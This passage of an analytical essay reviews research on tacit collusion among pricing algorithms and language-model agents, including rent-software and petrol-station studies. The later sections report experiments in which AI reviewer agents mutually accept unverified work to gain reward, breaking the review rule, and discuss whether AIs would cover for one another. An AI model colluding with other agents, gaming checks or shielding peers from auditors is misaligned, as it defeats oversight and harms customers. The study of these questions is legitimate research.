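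The simulation can't establish that real agents are easier to fool than people, because it includes no people and its author chose the size of every bias. The sellers also don't tell lies that anyone could check, because a more manipulative description is just a higher number in the formula. The results suggest, however, that the honesty of the ranking can matter more to a customer than how hard the sellers compete.

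On the evidence so far, AI buyers have no general advantage. The language-model buyer in Yang and colleagues' experiments usually chose listings with invented features over honest ones, and Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 customers kept going back to experts who had cheated them. Some of the biases look easy to fix. A developer could have an agent shuffle the listings before reading them and compare its choices across several orders, which a person scrolling down a page cannot do. False descriptions are harder to catch. If a seller falsely writes that a watch case is silicone and nothing else on the page contradicts it, closer reading won't help. The agent needs test results, earlier buyers' reports or evidence from a rival seller.

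## How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

A rival seller will supply that evidence only if it gains by doing so. Two sellers that have both inflated their claims may each earn more by staying silent. The same reasoning explains how firms can keep prices high without discussing them. Most evidence on tacit collusion concerns prices, because they are much easier to record than silence.

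### The condition for tacit collusion

Suppose each seller earns C per period while all of them keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the others earns D for one period. The others then start competing, so it earns N in every later period. Keeping the price high is worth C/(1 − δ) today, and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

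δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

For the two sellers with inflated claims, whose profits were 10, 14 and 5, the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44. The threat to compete is believable because competition is a Nash equilibrium.

If n equal sellers of an identical product together earn a profit of M, each gets M/n. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers and earns almost M. Competition afterwards pushes the price down to cost, so N is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Collusion gets harder as sellers join because each earns a smaller share of the profit and can gain more customers by undercutting the others.

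Sellers can end a price war by raising their prices again, but once one seller exposes another's false claims, customers will remember the lie. The threat of a counter-accusation also stops keeping a seller quiet if its own accusation would drive the rival out of business before the rival could respond.

### Speed, monitoring and the number of rivals

δ depends on the length of a period, here the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, profit that arrives a day late is worth about 0.9997 times the same profit today. The table gives δ for longer delays, along with the largest number of equal sellers that could sustain a high price.

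| Time rivals take to respond | δ | Most sellers that could collude |
|---|---|---|
| **One day** | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |
| **One month** | 0.992 | 126 |
| **One year** | 0.909 | 11 |
| **Three years** | 0.751 | 4 |

AI agents that check their rivals' prices every few minutes would respond to a price cut faster than any seller in the table. But a fast response matters only if customers can also switch providers quickly. When hospitals sign three-year contracts, an AI provider that wins them by undercutting its rivals keeps that gain for three years, however fast the rivals change their prices.

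The first row also shows the limits of the formula. Repricing every day is unlikely to be enough for 3,800 shops to keep prices high together. They would all have to settle on the same price without discussing it and interpret one another's price changes in the same way. Among sellers who reprice quickly, impatience probably isn't what prevents collusion.

Monitoring matters because some price cuts are hard to see. A price on a public website is visible to everyone, but a discount in a private contract is not. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to this case for two sellers. If a rival notices a cut with probability ρ, collusion holds when

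δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

With profits of 10, 14 and 5, the threshold is 0.44 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.62 if it notices half the time and 0.89 if it notices one time in ten. A rival can see an open accusation as easily as a posted price, but a private warning to one customer is harder to notice, like a secret discount. The formula assumes that a seller never wrongly concludes that a rival has cut its price. In practice, a seller whose sales drop may not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen, and could start a price war by mistake.

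Every seller has to meet the condition, so the least patient one determines whether collusion can last. A firm close to bankruptcy has reason to undercut even if its rivals are patient, and so does an AI agent whose operator has told it to maximise this month's profit. Sellers with different costs also prefer different prices, and a compromise is hard to reach without communication.

These obstacles matter only if the sellers make separate decisions. If ten shops all follow the recommendations of one pricing program, its developer could set their prices as a single owner would.

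Even patient sellers that can watch each other closely may not collude, because constant competition is also an equilibrium. Keppo and colleagues prove that sustaining any price between the competitive and monopoly levels requires a minimum level of patience, which rises with the price. Sufficiently patient sellers could therefore settle anywhere in that range, and only experiments and market data can show where they settle.

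### Programs that learned to charge more

In 2008, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak reported that simulated sellers learning by trial and error restricted their output, which raises prices, and called this collusion. But sellers with no memory of past actions restricted output even more. They couldn't punish a rival, so they may simply have failed to learn which output was most profitable.

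Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out to separate real collusion from failure to learn. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, here the two prices that the sellers charged last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the total discounted profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

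new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives new experience. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but it also tries random prices, often at first and less over time. The programs had no built-in model of demand, no instructions to collude, and no way to communicate.

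In the main version, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offered similar but not identical products. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The threshold δ was about 0.4 for the monopoly price and about 0.17 for a price of 1.70. The programs used a δ of 0.95, so in theory they could sustain any price from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, two sellers earned 85% of that extra profit, three earned 64% and four earned 56%. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later experiments found more of it.

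Making one seller's costs a quarter of the other's reduced the figure only from 85% to 71%. Uncertainty about who was in the market had a larger effect. When an extra seller entered and left at random, the programs captured less than 60% and punished price cuts only mildly.

One of the two main reasons Calvano and colleagues called this collusion was that the extra profit mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. At a δ of 0.35 it fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding, since the programs could not choose the exact competitive price. Programs without memory also made little extra profit.

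The researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the original level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3% to 4%.

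At one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is 97 years if prices change hourly, though prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what the program learned there would not carry over. When the researchers matched each program with a new partner, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

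### Do threats keep the prices high?

Critics accepted that the programs charged high prices but doubted that the threat of punishment was the reason. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes several of these challenges. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not deter them. Their prices fell to the competitive level once the programs also took into account what they would have earned at other prices. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from programs that could not punish rivals. Epivent and Lambin found that a program started a price war even when its rival had raised its price.

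Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning programs that tried enough random prices, according to a review in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

Calvano and colleagues replied in a later paper that some high prices are spurious, such as those that arise when programs start with overly optimistic estimates. They maintained that the collusion in their original experiment was genuine, because the programs responded to price cuts and colluded less when future profits were given less weight (a lower δ). The second point is weaker than it looks because, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, changing δ also changes how quickly the programs learn.

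Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the threats directly. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. Prices were again high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A forced one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

But cutting the price once and then returning to the old strategy is a poor way to undercut. The researchers calculated each program's best long-run plan against its partner's fixed strategy, and these plans raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Prices had stayed high because the programs never tried the more profitable strategies.

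Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation missed longer plans because it looked only for a profitable change in a single period. They also retrained five pairs, a small sample, using the original rule for when to stop learning, and the best plan still gained 10.4%.

The return to high prices may not reflect a threat either. In 89% of the pairs, every possible combination of past prices eventually led back to the same outcome, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92%, and taken it as evidence that their programs had learned to restart cooperation.

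The older paper also argues for punishment on the grounds that, after a small forced cut, both programs went below the reduced price before recovering. This seems odd if they were just returning to their usual prices. But the programs had little experience of other prices, so their tables could easily have led them to lower prices on the way back.

Another test paired each program with an artificial rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then priced competitively forever. A program that accounted for this threat should have kept its own price high. Instead, 77% of the programs undercut the rival within four periods and never returned to the high price.

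The finding of high prices still stands after these results, but the price war that follows a price cut is poor evidence that a threat of retaliation keeps prices high. In theory, prices can stay high with or without such a threat. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep charging a high price whatever their rivals do, and others under which a price cut triggers lasting competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise without threats among broad families of reasonable programs, not just badly designed ones.

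The cause of high prices affects what to expect from more capable sellers, even though customers pay the same either way. If prices are high only because no program has found the right way to undercut, a more capable one might find it and bring prices down. If threats keep prices high, more capable sellers may collude more reliably. Results from Q-learning also may not carry over to real markets, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes a lack of evidence that firms use it widely to set prices. Unlike Q-learning programs, language models have been trained on text that describes price wars before they set any prices.

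### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when German petrol stations began using pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing that suggested a switch to an algorithm. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

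Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions made at brand headquarters, which influence whether a station adopts the software but are less likely to reflect local conditions.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The margin is a small part of the pump price, so if a station had been making 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would cost drivers about 2 cents a litre.

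Margins did not rise at stations with a local monopoly, which had no local rival to collude with. Software that merely forecast demand better should have helped those stations too. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that the software may have weakened competition.

The study can't show how the software raised margins. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have matched them so fast that cutting was no longer profitable. Either explanation fits the finding that margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software. The result also depends on the study having identified the adopters correctly.

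### Rents in the United States

Landlords in the United States can buy software that recommends a rent for each flat. The largest supplier, RealPage, has faced lawsuits accusing it of helping landlords avoid competition, and it settled one with the Justice Department in 2025. Landlords who use the same software could coordinate by following its advice, without the trial and error that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed to learn to coordinate. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommended rents.

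Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested whether pricing software only helped its users respond better to the market or also coordinated their prices. They combined rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 with adoption dates gathered by hand from surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019 the data covered more than 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

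During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than comparable buildings. During the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty flats. The recession result is good evidence that the software responded to demand, because coordination would have kept rents up. The recovery result could reflect either a response to demand or coordination.

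The researchers also found that in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. If the program only helped landlords respond faster to demand, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction, so faster responses can't explain this pattern by themselves. Unusually high costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it.

To account for differences in cost, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They used the estimates to predict what landlords would charge in two scenarios, one where each landlord maximised its own profit and one where all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Until late 2017, RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO were the two dominant programs. For both, the predictions based on joint profit fitted the data better. The researchers found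 no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

They estimate that coordination raised the rent of each affected flat by an average of $25 a month. Across the 4.2 million flats using the software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, though the paper's own total is $1.5 billion.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a much larger figure. It is $70 a month per flat in buildings that use the software, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

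The Council took its demand figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, according to its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), so its estimate is not independent confirmation. A 1% rent increase reduces demand for a building's flats by about 4.8% if only that building raises its rent, but by only about 1.9% if all buildings do, because renters have fewer alternatives. The Council assumed that the figure for users of the software was between these two, depending on how widely landlords used it. Its calculation estimates the cost of coordination if it happens but doesn't test whether it does. The Council also acknowledges that it held these responses fixed as prices rose, which is unrealistic according to economic theory.

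One of several objections to the rent studies is that pooling landlords' data can change rents even if each landlord still acts alone. A landlord who learns that demand is strong across the city may charge more without concern for a rival's profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, and their new model tries to separate this effect from collusion.

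An article in PYMNTS drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argues that landlords with nearly full buildings gain little from coordinating. They have few flats to offer tenants who leave a rival over a rent increase, so they already hardly compete with that rival. This could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. The article also notes that a landlord acting alone may leave a flat empty in the hope of a higher rent later, so high rents and vacancies don't by themselves indicate coordination.

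RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 offered another possible test of coordination, because it put both programs under one owner. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. That would fit with the programs never having coordinated their users, but it could also be because RealPage kept the programs separate after the purchase, so little may have changed for landlords.

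Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and did not observe any act of coordination. Inspecting the code might settle the matter by showing whether the software calculates each rent from the demand for one building or for all its users' buildings together.

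## Experiments on collusion among language-model agents

A laboratory market avoids the main difficulty of the rent studies, because the experimenters know the price that competition would produce. When the sellers are language models, the experimenters can also read what each one wrote before it set its price. Language models also don't need the long training in the market that is one of the main obstacles to using programs like Calvano and colleagues' in a real business.

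### Two sellers that keep notes

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed the test that most later studies have adapted. They took the two-seller market from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 set both sellers' prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent's prompt listed its costs, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, but not the demand formula. The agents could not send messages. GPT-4 has no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which the software pasted into its next prompt.

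The researchers did not ask the agents to collude or tell them that their rival was a program. They tried two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. In the first, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

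Each prompt got 21 runs. Over the last 50 periods, sellers with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sellers with the first prompt usually charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt's effect did not come from supplying that fact.

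The prompts may have led the agents to this result, since both tell the agent to think about the long run, and a warning against undermining profitability could easily discourage price cuts. But firms want long-run profit, and a manager might write either prompt without thinking of collusion. A cautious merchant who asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead its user into a cartel got a firm no, and so could have started using it in good faith and still ended up charging collusive prices.

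Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed in quality. When the researchers gave one seller the first prompt and the other the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the second prompt undercut the other and earned more. Firms that write their own prompts may therefore have some reason to prefer the more competitive wording.

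In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price reached a collusive level, 1.79, but each seller earned only 27.2 per period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under a monopoly. The demand formula implies that each would have earned about 32.5 if both had steadily charged 1.79, so their prices must have differed from each other or varied over time. In a follow-up paper, the same group found that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also tended to overcharge, to varying degrees.

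### Did the sellers fear a price war?

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first prompt.

A language model's stated reasons do not always drive its behaviour, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the reasons their agents gave affected the prices they set. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them by almost the same amount. Worry about price wars therefore raises prices, though the increase was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

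The sellers also responded to each other's prices, but weakly. With the first prompt, a seller whose rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous period tended to charge about 0.01 less itself, and about half of any change carried over to the next period. If the rival kept its price 0.10 lower permanently, the seller would eventually lower its own by about 0.02. Under the market's demand formula, a seller facing such a mild response could permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 and earn about 6% more profit.

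This calculation relies on how the sellers responded to ordinary price changes, and they might have responded more harshly to a sudden large cut. But the sellers held back from price cuts that would probably have been profitable, which resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in Q-learning programs.

### High prices from bad play

As with the Q-learning programs, high prices may only mean that the sellers have failed to find the best price. Fish and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the model that priced best as a monopolist. This check is sensible, but a model can price well as a monopolist and still misjudge a rival.

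Another check, also used by Calvano and colleagues, is whether prices fall when sellers care less about the future. Fish and colleagues tried this by telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 under the second prompt), and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. But the instruction was vague. A seller with a discount factor δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and in theory it could still collude.

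Keppo and colleagues gave their agents an exact discount factor instead. Patient sellers had a δ of 0.95, and short-sighted ones had a δ of 0, so only the current period counted for them. Most experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and ran ten times for each condition. A smaller set used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and ran five times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. The table compares average prices with the competitive price of 1.47.

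| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| **Both short-sighted** | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| **Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices** | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

The DeepSeek results are the best evidence in this group of studies that high prices can come from something other than poor play. Short-sighted sellers found the competitive price almost exactly, and the same model charged 22% more when it had a reason to care about the future. In those patient runs, sellers again wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars.

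The 10% rise in mixed pairs does not require collusion. A patient seller can gain by raising its price if a short-sighted rival will partly match the increase. Under the demand formula, the patient seller would earn the most by charging about 1.65, and its rival's most profitable reply would be about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the two charged 1.65 and 1.60.

GPT-5-mini also charged more when it was patient, which Keppo and colleagues take as support for their main findings. But its prices look like mistakes, some too high and others too low. The patient pair's price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price, and at that price each seller would earn only about 7% more than under competition. The short-sighted pair charged barely more than the unit cost of 1, and either seller could have more than tripled its profit that period by raising its price to about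 1.33. In the mixed pair, a seller that cared only about the current period could have earned about 30% more by cutting its price from 2.00 to 1.69, and fear of future punishment cannot explain why it didn't.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), whose main experiment involves no market, also reports a small pricing pilot in which a newer model gave similarly awkward results. Cahyono ran five markets with GPT-6-Luna as the sellers, using the first prompt from Fish and colleagues. In three of them the sellers settled into a range around the monopoly price, and in the other two they stayed above it. He then replaced one seller in each of the three colluding markets with a fresh copy of the model. Both prices stayed within the range in only 9 of the next 30 periods, because the newcomers had no history to learn from and opened with even higher prices, near the ceiling given in the prompt.

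Fish and colleagues' original prompt also named a price ceiling, which was more than twice the monopoly price. Some of the high prices in such experiments may therefore come from agents that start near the ceiling and stop lowering their prices partway down. This can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek sellers that gave no weight to the future did lower their prices all the way. But without such sellers for comparison, an experiment can't reliably distinguish an incomplete search from collusion.

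### Sellers that choose how much to produce

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, took another approach to the problem of poor play by first testing whether their agents could compete at all. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises, so firms collude by producing less. The agents also decided how much to invest in lowering their costs. They saw past prices and total output but not the formulas behind them.

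GPT-4 first played against a simple program that always produced the competitive quantity. In all three runs, it found the most profitable response after an average of 30 periods. It then faced a program that each period chose the most profitable reply to the previous period's output, and all three runs again ended at the competitive price. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o performed worse, so the researchers continued with GPT-4.

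When two GPT-4 agents faced each other, they often produced far less than the competitive quantity, sometimes only half as much. Across nine runs, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and the price sometimes more than doubled. (The paper's summary gives the peak as 200% above the competitive price, but its results give it as 200% of that price.) Profits were usually higher than under competition, though the two firms didn't always share the gain evenly.

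Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately. They note that the same agents almost always made the best investment decision, and that if each firm had chosen its most profitable response to the other, the two would have returned to competition within about three rounds from any point in the experiment. This shows that the agents could have returned to competition quickly, but not that GPT-4 recognized this and chose not to. The investment decision was much easier than choosing output, because investing the maximum was nearly always best whatever the rival did. A rival that keeps changing its strategy is also harder to learn from than a program with a fixed rule.

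GPT-4 could compete when its rival did, so a simple lack of ability is still a less likely explanation. The researchers also tried five firms of different sizes, with market shares from 5% to 35%. In three runs, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms cut their output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive quantity and sometimes earned over twice its competitive profit. All five ran on GPT-4, so a built-in tendency to produce too little cannot explain why the smallest firm behaved differently. A small firm gains a lot from selling more at a high price because its extra output barely lowers that price.

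### What happens with more sellers?

Collusion is about as easy as it can be when there are only two sellers. Keppo and colleagues also ran their market with three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers, and reported price rises of 36%, 11% and 3%, respectively. They conclude that collusion becomes more fragile as the number of sellers grows and does not emerge with five.

These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers as their benchmark. Competition lowers prices further when more firms take part, so the last column of the table uses a separate benchmark for each market, calculated from the paper's demand formula.

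| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Rise over 1.47, as published | Rise over the matching competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| **Three** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| **Four** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| **Five** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

When each market is compared with the benchmark for its number of sellers, four sellers overcharge by about as much as two, and five still overcharge by 15%. The five-seller figure is, if anything, too low, because those runs never settled and the price used, 1.51, is the average of the lowest price in the final period. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge, though three copies of a model might easily pick such a round number by chance.

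More sellers did make agreement slower. Two sellers took 195 periods on average to meet the stopping rule, three took 208 and four took 542. With five, the notes became defensive and the prices kept moving. But it isn't clear that the remaining 15% is collusion. Five patient agents watching one another's changing prices might just have trouble finding the competitive price, and Keppo and colleagues report no runs with three or more short-sighted sellers to compare them with.

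A stopping rule based on similar prices ended most two-seller runs after about 200 periods, so these experiments show that sellers reach a high price together but not how long they would maintain it.

### Copies of one model and mixed markets

Two copies of a model receive the same training and often make the same guess. In the pricing experiments above, this could produce matching high prices without either seller understanding the other. Cahyono notes that Aharon and colleagues found in 2026 that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they cannot communicate.

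Keppo and colleagues paired two different kinds of seller, a patient DeepSeek agent and a Q-learning program. The two never met the stopping rule within 1,000 periods. At the end, the lower of their prices was 2% above the competitive price when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. The DeepSeek agent wrote about holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program kept jumping between prices, and the agent then lowered its price to match.

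The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, but the evidence for this is rather weak. They had trained the Q-learning programs against each other, so much of the breakdown may come from the change of partner. Calvano and colleagues' programs also lost most of their extra profit when their partners changed. A thousand periods is also very little time for a Q-learning program to adapt.

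In another experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model competed against a 14-billion-parameter version. The pair took more than twice as long as two identical sellers to settle on a price, but reached almost the same one, 1.78. In the run the researchers describe, the larger model held its price steady, while the smaller one changed its price more often and eventually followed. Because both models belong to the same family and learned from the same DeepSeek model, this is a weak test of whether models from different developers would coordinate.

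Another reason to doubt the price-setting results is that the simulated customers follow a fixed formula, whereas real customers can change their habits, look for a new supplier or complain to a regulator. Fish and colleagues added random shocks, but no one has yet checked the results against a real market, because firms have only recently begun to let language models set prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Air Lines, which uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares.

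### Letting a model rewrite the instructions

If small changes in wording can raise prices, a program that searches for profitable wording might find wording that leads to collusion even if no one is looking for it. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.2. Two sellers competed in four simulated markets, each lasting 30 periods. A language model then read the records and rewrote a page of strategic advice, which both sellers received in the next round. It did this three times. Tian barred the advice from mentioning particular prices or carrying secret messages.

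By the third round, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The behaviour carried over to four new markets. But the sellers' total profit did not change significantly, so they seem to have divided it more evenly without taking more from their customers.

The advice is easy to read, an advantage of this method over Q-learning. One version told sellers to "ratchet" their prices upward when a competitor's prices rose. The last version told them to avoid matching the rival's price exactly and to stop experimenting after a couple of weak results. Tian interprets this advice as tacit coordination. Some of it could help sellers coordinate, but the last version also recommended a price clearly below the competitor's. Two sellers who both followed that recommendation would undercut each other.

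The two sellers also shared an adviser that saw both firms' records and aimed to increase their total profit. This arrangement is more like landlords following the same pricing software than rivals each improving their own instructions. If each seller had its own optimiser seeking only that seller's profit, the search might well favour undercutting, as happened when Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different prompts.

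### When sellers can send messages

The sellers in all of these experiments could communicate only through their prices or output. Real agents will often have email or some other channel, which makes explicit collusion possible.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let each seller send one message per round to all the other sellers. One experiment switched the messages off for comparison. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade takes place when a buyer bids at least as much as a seller asks. The agents traded an unspecified metal at the midpoint between the two offers, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 produced a price of $93. Language models played both buyers and sellers, which makes demand less artificial than if a fixed formula determined it.

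Groups of sellers running on different models did not always collude less than groups running on a single model. This weakens the objection that collusion depends on the agents being copies of the same model, at least where sellers can communicate. It is also a reason not to rely on a variety of models to prevent collusion.

Cahyono ran a small pilot of this auction with GPT-6-Luna and noticed a flaw in its design. There were five buyers, and each of the five sellers could sell only one lot per round, so a seller that undercut the others would still sell one lot, only at a lower price. All five sellers asked the same price in every round of the pilot, but after 20 rounds only one of the five sessions was trading more than $2 above the competitive price of $90. Identical prices are therefore poor evidence of collusion in this market. Even sellers whose memory Cahyono had wiped looked up the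 last price in the public record and matched it.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on simulated businesses, gave its agents more freedom in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business. Fish and colleagues cite it as a case in which language models colluded by communicating through channels other than their prices. They suggest that collusion could be more pronounced in real markets than in their own experiment, which allowed no such channels. However, sellers that make written agreements leave evidence, unlike sellers that merely avoid undercutting each other.

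### Does collusion outlast its cause?

A regulator who finds two agents colluding might remove the incentive to collude or replace one of the agents. The main experiment in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* tests both remedies, although its agents are colleagues who check each other's work rather than rivals selling to customers. The set-up comes from Shi and colleagues, who had found collusion in 94% of their runs across ten models.

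Two agents, Alice and Bob, each examine a piece of code and decide whether it contains a bug. They then exchange short messages and vote to accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, but a log has at least 2,000 characters and a message can hold only 200. An honest agent must therefore always reject. But each verdict that correctly judges the work earns 10 points, and most of the work is good, so accepting is usually rewarded. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

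He let pairs play until they had colluded twice, saved their history, and continued it under different conditions. He collected 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops and agents know it** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
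| **10-point penalty with an audit warning** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, one agent replaced** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward stops, both memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the collusion. Once started, the collusion no longer depended on the reward. Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding, because the new agent always rejected the work it reviewed. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

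If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer. Cahyono could end the collusion completely by wiping both agents' memories. Allowing longer messages also worked. Agents that could read the complete log went back to checking it and rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted.

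The first remedy is harder to apply to a market because an operator can wipe only its own agent's memory, and a public record of past prices may be enough to restart the pattern, as it was in the auction pilot. It is also debatable how bad the agents' behaviour was, since nobody could follow the rule and still approve good work, and a summary of the evidence is a reasonable substitute for a log that won't fit. When Cahyono repeated the experiment with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, telling the agents that the reward had stopped ended nearly all of the collusion, though he had only five histories to test.

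However, the experiment comes closer than any of the pricing studies to the case where rivals keep quiet about each other's faults. Sellers in those studies chose only prices or quantities, so they had nothing to lie about or expose. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. A truthful "no" took 10 points from the partner. The colluding agents had just accepted each other's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet all 60 answers to the auditor were truthful. In another test, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it as a favour, since he had accepted hers. She accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

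These agents had developed a shared habit without becoming loyal to each other. But telling the truth harmed only the partner, and the auditor asked a direct question. Honesty is harder for two sellers that have both inflated their claims, because exposing the other would invite an accusation in return, and usually nobody asks.

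## Whether much more capable AI systems would agree not to expose one another

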